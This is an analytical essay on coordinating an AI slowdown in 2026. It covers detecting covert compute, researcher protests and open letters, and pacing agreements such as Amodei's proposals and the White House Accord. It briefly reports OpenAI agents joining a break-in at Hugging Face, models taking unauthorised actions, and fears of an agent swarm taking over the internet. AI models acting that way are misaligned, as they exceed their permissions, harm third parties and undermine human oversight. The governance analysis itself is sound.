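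Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that more work could account for much of the remainder, but that about a million chips would still be missing, enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips each.

A sales record also shows only the first buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total compute.

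Governments could detect hidden programmes more easily if they worked together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could jointly find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But the estimate depends on chip makers opening their customer records and on both rivals wanting the search to succeed.

### Satellite images and electricity data

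Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while small ones can use the same kinds as ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt limit comes from this single test, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

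Electricity records can help because a data centre uses almost as much power at night as by day. However, cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and a foreign investigator needs the local power company's cooperation to get the records. Inspectors could also visit every data centre above 10 megawatts, since the world has between 335 and 1,325 of them, by an estimate that probably leaves some out. Visiting the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts would be much harder.

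Outside analysts can sometimes estimate a site's capacity as well as its location. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But a data centre running models for customers looks the same from above as one training a secret model.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, compare them with supply records and ask to see logs of how the chips have been used. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. Governments have long experience with on-site inspection. Scher notes that the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

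Inspectors also need to know where to go. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member state to demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No state has ever used this right. Even at the right site, AI inspectors could not tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown.

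### Devices that report how chips are used

With better technology, data centres could stay open under such an agreement. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Security features inside a chip keep a record of its work. They could give the most complete picture, but the inspecting side has to trust the chip's maker, and owners might have to replace older chips.
- Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner has declared.
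- Sensors measure a data centre's power use, which indicates how much computing took place in total. Inspectors also re-run samples of the declared work on computers they trust. If the samples match but the declared work adds up to less than the total, the chips were also doing something else.

None of these is ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around all three until researchers solve a long list of problems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying compliance with rules for AI in weapons.

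At least two start-ups are working on the problem. Lucid Computing is building software that reports whether a chip is training a model or running an approved one, and Amodo Design re-runs parts of a data centre's work, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). Neither method would find an undeclared data centre.

### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

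People can reveal undeclared sites and undeclared work at known ones. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes close to ready because they need no new technology. Scher suggests paying rewards and offering asylum to whistleblowers' families.

One informant is enough to reveal a hidden project, so, as in the unilateralist's curse, detection becomes more likely as more people work on it. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. With 100 employees, it is under 10 per cent. As AI agents take over more of the research, a covert project will need fewer people who might report it.

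Whether a programme stays hidden also depends on the loyalty of the people who work on it. The Manhattan Project largely kept its secrets from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, which found willing spies. Biopreparat stayed mostly hidden until a senior insider defected.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by letting inspectors question staff. The value of interviews depends on how well people lie. The CIA and NSA require all their personnel to take polygraph tests but, as Scher points out, scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening.

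Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit agents without the other side's consent. Arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards accepted some unilateral monitoring and prohibited interference with it. Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than earlier weapons programmes because only the chips and data centres are physically conspicuous. A government may also be unable to share its evidence without exposing the source. Open records avoid this problem, though they are selective. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents and reports that the armed forces were acquiring American chips and AI models trained on them.

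### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

The AI Futures Project has published one of the few numerical estimates. It gives an 80 per cent chance that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before an agreement with the United States, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. These figures come from a comment that quotes the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*. The group calls the modelling its best guess and says its members had different intuitions.

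That range would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. Even 20,000 chips in one place would exceed the 10,000 H100s at which satellites start to find data centres reliably. A state that has obtained chips secretly therefore still has to run them without anyone noticing.

Researchers have published less about how soon a hidden project would be discovered. If the chance of discovery were 30 per cent a year, a project would have a 49 per cent chance of staying hidden for two years and a 17 per cent chance of lasting five, with an average of 3.3 years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to an agreed pace despite a detection delay of that length if racing carries a 10 per cent yearly risk of disaster, but not if the risk is 6 per cent.

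### What to conclude from finding nothing

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a covert programme. It consults three independent sources, which would miss such a programme with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and finds no sign of one in any of them.

If the programme exists, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it does not exist, and the sources never give false alarms, they are certain to find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the programme exists is now:

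(0.2 × 0.21) / (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.042 / 0.842, or about 5 per cent.

Three mediocre sources have reduced the probability by three quarters. However, the sources are not independent if the same precaution defeats several of them at once, which may happen. The next table keeps each source's chance of missing a programme the same and changes only how much the misses overlap.

| How the misses overlap | Chance that all three miss | Probability that the programme exists |
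|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21% | 5.0% |
| 40% of programmes are invisible to every source | 42% | 9.4% |
| The weaker sources find only what the best one finds | 50% | 11.1% |

In the middle case, even an unlimited number of further searches of the same kind would only lower the probability from 9.4 to 9.1 per cent, because none of them could find the invisible programmes. The government would learn more by adding one source that works differently, such as an informant to supplement satellites.

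The result also depends on how suspicious the government was at the start. If it began with a 50 per cent suspicion, it would still have a 17 per cent suspicion after three independent searches found nothing. If each source wrongly reports a programme 5 per cent of the time when there is none, at least one alarm from the three would raise a 20 per cent suspicion only to about 58 per cent, so a government that treated every alarm as proof would often accuse an innocent rival.

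No search can rule out a hidden programme completely, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay on what AI can learn from nuclear verification, advises against worst-case thinking. General Groves assumed the worst about the German bomb, though his caution is easier to defend if a single mistake could lose a country the war.

### Why detection is becoming harder

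A covert project can use a smaller site if training needs less compute. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of its top speed takes about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations, the limit on training in one proposed agreement. If better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by 90 per cent, 1,000 chips could do it in a month, in a building that satellites might well miss.

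How much a small hidden site matters depends on what the government fears. A rival with 1 per cent of the world's compute would probably fall far behind open projects that use the same improved methods. But if models become dangerous above a fixed level of ability, falling costs will eventually allow a small hidden site to build one, even if other projects are far ahead.

Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of fewer than eight H100 chips. Research he cites found that experiments on clusters that small produced about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project needs more chips at some point to reach the frontier.

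A hidden programme could also spread its computing over many sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the institute's own draft agreement did not deal adequately with this possibility. MIRI therefore tightened the definition of the chip clusters that owners must register, which it says would nearly double the cost of cheating. It also argues that so many sites would need too many technicians to stay secret. This argument is plausible, but the cost figure comes from a simulation that extrapolates beyond any experiment so far.

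Data centres have many ordinary uses, so it is hard to confirm a suspicion that one hosts a secret AI programme. A large data centre on a military base might run payroll, process satellite images or train a frontier model.

### Inspection and military secrets

Governments could settle such doubts by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors might learn what a military model can do, which data it was trained on or which targets it is analysing. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets the central political challenge for some agreements.

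Disagreement over inspections helped prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

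The main proposals for AI are meant to let inspectors confirm that a rule has been kept without seeing anything else. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides build and check a special data centre together. Simple devices in each country's ordinary data centres would record what the chips did. The shared centre would test those records against the agreed rules, and only the result would leave it. An inspector might learn that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, but not what the model was for.

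This arrangement moves the problem of trust to the checking equipment, which a hidden flaw could turn into a tool for spying. China is already suspicious of such Western technology. Free Times mentions that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Baker and colleagues recommend that if a device can also switch chips off, several parties should have to approve its use.

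War on the Rocks doubts that better technology will remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy. AI tools that help inspectors find violations also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking data. If the host responds by releasing less, the remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. Exempting military sites would protect secrets but prevent inspectors from checking the places where a covert programme is most likely to be.

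### The nuclear record

Nuclear inspectors have faced similar problems, with mixed results. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered it after Iraq's defeat, when they had much wider access. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that lets inspectors visit some undeclared places and look for traces of nuclear material. In early 2003 inspectors reported no sign that Iraq had revived its programme. The United States invaded despite this report and later confirmed it.

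Nuclear material gives off radiation, which helps inspectors. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) reports that inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions, and argues that AI offers no comparable signal. This is true of a model's behaviour, but inspectors can still measure the chips and power that large-scale training requires.

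*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic, concluding that with enough preparation, verifying AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than the tasks nuclear arms control has managed. The preparation includes privacy-preserving ways to check hardware and a partial inspection system that governments set up early and can expand quickly. However, the comparison with nuclear weapons will no longer hold if dangerous models come to need far fewer chips.

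## How AI researchers have tried to coordinate among themselves

Governments may need years to agree on inspections, but researchers can act sooner by refusing work, withholding results, signing joint statements or resigning. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that the best researchers have bargaining power because they are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are almost impossible to replace, so a company would negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to leave.

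### Refusing military work

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. When Google's staff learned that their company was contributing, more than 3,000 signed a letter in April 2018 asking it to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew its contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

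The protest changed Google but did not stop Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company that welcomes military business, took over much of the work, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on the company's main Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion. In February 2025, Google dropped the weapons pledge that its staff had won less than seven years earlier. In April 2026 it announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

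In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a laboratory for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. On 4 April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the laboratory would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that promise almost at once, adding that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, and Walsh ended the boycott less than a week after it began.

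The boycott succeeded because KAIST depends on foreign collaborators and could easily meet the demand. But the laboratory stayed open, and nobody outside could check whether KAIST kept its promise. If KAIST's president was telling the truth, the boycott stopped no work, because the university had not begun any on such weapons. Hanwha could also have developed them elsewhere, since a university boycott does little harm to an arms company.

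In February 2026, when Anthropic refused to lift its last two restrictions on military use of Claude, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands too. They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this could work only while employees did not know their counterparts' positions. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later supported Anthropic in court.

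OpenAI still announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and Google followed in April. The letter may have influenced the terms, because OpenAI soon added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, but OpenAI was also facing much wider public criticism at the time.

Some employees now want more than letters. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind's London office, which employs about 1,200 people, are due to vote on a union that would seek the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Sofia Liguori, who helped to organise there before resigning in October, had concluded that petitions were not enough and said that staff "should have gone on strike this year".

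Astral Codex Ten suggests a way to stop work from moving to a competitor. If OpenAI's leaders ordered a model design whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic would otherwise build it first, OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike rather than build it. Both groups could then refuse. Talks between unions also attract less antitrust scrutiny than talks between companies. But such a strike cannot extend to a Chinese developer or a classified programme, and staff lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work, with models already writing most of Anthropic's code.

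### Holding back results

Researchers who withhold results under publication norms give up credit instead of a job. These norms work best when few people have a result and rivals are unlikely to find it soon, as when American physicists withheld their work on fission in 1940. AI researchers have seen how much a single paper can help a rival. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and Lawfare notes that OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

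No journal editor or funder can enforce a norm against publishing dangerous AI methods, because anyone can post a paper online. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, but only after the work was done. The leading companies now keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, which makes it easy to withhold dangerous ones but also lets the companies hide unwelcome findings. According to The American Bazaar, the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 after complaining to colleagues that it had become reluctant to publish research critical of AI use. A norm against publishing dangerous methods would therefore need an exception for evidence of danger.

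### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

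According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Figures quoted by thezvi suggest that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The share was higher among senior researchers. xAI was absent. A copy of the first day's list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 267 anonymous signers, almost a quarter of the total.

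OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

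The signers' comments reveal how little they agreed on:

- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he thought had shown interest in cooperating.
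- Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules for public models alone would push the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders could not examine.

People with all these views could sign the request because it was so modest. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that they would agree on when or how to use it. IFP, an American think tank, also found the term "pacing" vague but thought some preparation was justified.

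Several critics saw this as an attempt to protect the leading companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it outrageous for America's two leading labs to seek limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Some signers shared the worry, including Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed rules that serve the companies they regulate. Whatever the signers intended, the effect would depend on the rules. Limits on only the most capable models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up, whereas requiring every developer to have an expensive licence would protect the leaders.

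Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained more simply that "they could just stop." This is unfair to an employee who would stop if rivals did too, but it is a better criticism of chief executives, who can talk to one another. In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei could not agree on a pause and then approach China's leader. Antitrust law may be part of the reason. Two people told The Irish Times, for *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), that companies fear such a deal would be illegal. But antitrust law does not prevent a chief executive from publicly proposing what a pause should involve and who would have to join.

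### What a public count can change

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose 100 researchers are working on a risky project. Seventy would stop if at least 60 others did, and the other 30 would never stop. Each of the 70 guesses that only 20 colleagues feel the same way, so they all carry on. Then the 70 sign a public list of people who would stop if 60 others did. Each now sees 69 other names, which is enough, and knows that the other signers can see this too. The list lets all 70 stop without changing what any of them wants.

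A confidential poll might not have worked. If someone had privately told each of the 70 the result, each would have known that enough colleagues were willing, but not that those colleagues knew it too, and so might still have expected the others to carry on.

Publishing a count can also backfire. If only 50 people had been willing, each would have seen 49 other names and learned that they were too few. Managers who feared a walkout could then have stopped worrying.

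*Pacing the Frontier* falls well short of the list in this example, because its signers agreed that tools for slowing down should exist but did not promise to stop if enough others did. A race also depends more on which companies slow down than on how many individuals want to, and nearly half of the first day's signers worked at Anthropic. A conditional promise would be more useful, such as one to stop a certain kind of work once half the researchers at every leading developer had promised the same. Signing it would take more courage, so rivals would have more reason to believe it.

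### What followed the letters of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter bolder than *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but few of them worked at the leading developers. At first anyone could enter any name, and some signatures were fake, so the list was a poor basis for common knowledge. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI that year. The letter helped bring AI safety to governments' attention, and Britain held the first international summit on it that November.

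The 2026 signers had more influence over the companies but asked them for much less. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) attributes these pauses partly to the letter, though the incidents alone were reason enough. On 28 August, a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI started training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. The companies had given up nothing by endorsing the letter, and their leaders did not begin to commit publicly to a slower pace until September.

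### Resignations

By then one of the signers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and on 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

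People had reason to take Coxon seriously. Axios reported that he left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Colleagues who stayed also backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. This is one person's guess, but his job is to solve the problem, and he gains nothing obvious by admitting that he hasn't.

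According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that Anthropic's safety work is real but not enough to withstand the pressure of the race. He did not accuse the company of any specific wrongdoing. He had worked there for only four months, and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

How many people a resignation reaches depends heavily on luck and timing. Jan Leike made similar charges when he left OpenAI in 2024, and 6.1 million people viewed his post. Mrinank Sharma's warning when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime, and that a claim can seem more plausible just because people keep repeating it. Coxon's much larger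 audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

Coxon's resignation did prompt others to act. The Irish Times spoke to a dozen employees of leading companies, and six said some workers were now urging senior executives to pause. Within days Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Both men had already supported the idea in July, so the resignation probably affected the timing of their statements more than their views.

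At least three more people left that autumn. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because he was helping to design chips that would make AI faster and cheaper. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued that AI needs precautions like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. Liguori worked on electricity grids, but she would not stay at Google while it expanded its military business. She also thought that talk of rogue AI distracted people from what executives were choosing to do now.

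If the most cautious tenth of a safety team resigns, the remaining staff will also be slightly less worried on average and readier to approve the next model. Those who resign may join a competing lab, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic, where he now leads safety research. His move may be good for safety overall if Anthropic listens to him more than his old employer did, but it does not slow any lab down.

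### What surveys of researchers show

People who sign letters or resign are not typical, so surveys are a better guide to how many of their colleagues might join them. Researchers' opinions of military work depend on the task. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences and found that 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *Cool Projects*, surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry and found that 78 per cent felt positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. A boycott of all military AI would therefore attract far fewer people than a boycott of autonomous weapons.

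Researchers are more divided about speed. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Yet 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, so many evidently wanted more safety work without wanting AI to slow down.

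These surveys all predate the models and break-ins of 2026, so opinion may have shifted. For a more recent but much smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees were split over whether governments should set fixed limits, but almost all favoured more transparency. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most capable of AI research for themselves, out of public view.

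## Agreements between companies and between governments

Rivals that want to slow down together can change what each gains by racing, for instance by promising to share the winnings. They can also let outsiders monitor them, so that each learns what the other is doing, or set a penalty for cheating. Most of the measures that AI companies and governments agreed to in 2026 give somebody more information, and almost none carry a penalty.

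### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

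He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Every leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
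- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay, and that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected that the leading company should not decide how fast everyone develops it. His objection is stronger against limits that the companies negotiate among themselves than against evaluators, who mainly restrain the company that admits them.

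The evaluators have already produced useful findings. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that its AI development was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, arguing that it could help competitors speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access, unlike a bank examiner's, depends on company policy. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies, to protect trade secrets, have not given evaluators everything they promised.

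### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company, acting on its own, had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that time.

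Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A delay at one company postpones the first dangerous model only if that company would have built it first, and then by no more than its lead. If Anthropic were ten days ahead of OpenAI, a six-week delay would postpone that model by ten days. Anthropic can also recover some of the lost time because its smaller experiments continue. If every leading developer waited six weeks, the postponement could be much closer to six weeks.

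According to Fudan University, Anthropic argued in June that pausing alone would accomplish much less than a pause that bound leading developers in several countries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made the same point about the companies' summer slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Outsiders also can't easily verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough and which research counts as safety work. The author still believes the company moved something, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter if Anthropic let them publish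 what they found.

Amodei's better argument for acting alone is that others copy good behaviour. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This "race to the top" can spread easy precautions, but it has not yet spread a long delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore asks for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI improves itself, and block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds until safety has caught up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, so the 14-day rule is much weaker than what it wants Congress to impose.

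He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi would like him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included those states, since his answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

### The White House Accord

Between the two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed a much weaker document, the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

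Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

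The accord contains no deadlines or penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" have the four layers, a statement nobody can prove false. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* ends with the companies "committed to doing this". But the former official is right that the accord leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged. The accord also doesn't mention pacing, although several of the signatories had called for it two weeks earlier.

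Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, makes the case for the accord in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The companies want customers to trust them, many of their staff are worried, and they see dangerous models before anyone else. A public promise also gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a way to act, because it can treat a broken promise as deception of the public. That threat would be stronger if the promises were more precise. The start-up founders in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* liked the accord for the simpler reason that light regulation would mean higher profits.

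President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023. Sanger (2026) notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the companies say their early-warning systems have failed since then, but that the new accord goes further in one respect, by bringing outside experts into development. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* replies that every signatory already operates all four layers. If Congress later turns the accord into law, smaller competitors will have to pay for systems the signatories have already built, unless the law covers only developers of frontier models.

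*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

### Antitrust law

Five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California had already asked the companies for a real agreement. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged the companies to immediately establish a jointly negotiated "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and to let third parties verify it. The legislators did not propose a speed limit or a penalty. They presented the framework as an addition to legislation, needed because governments move more slowly than AI.

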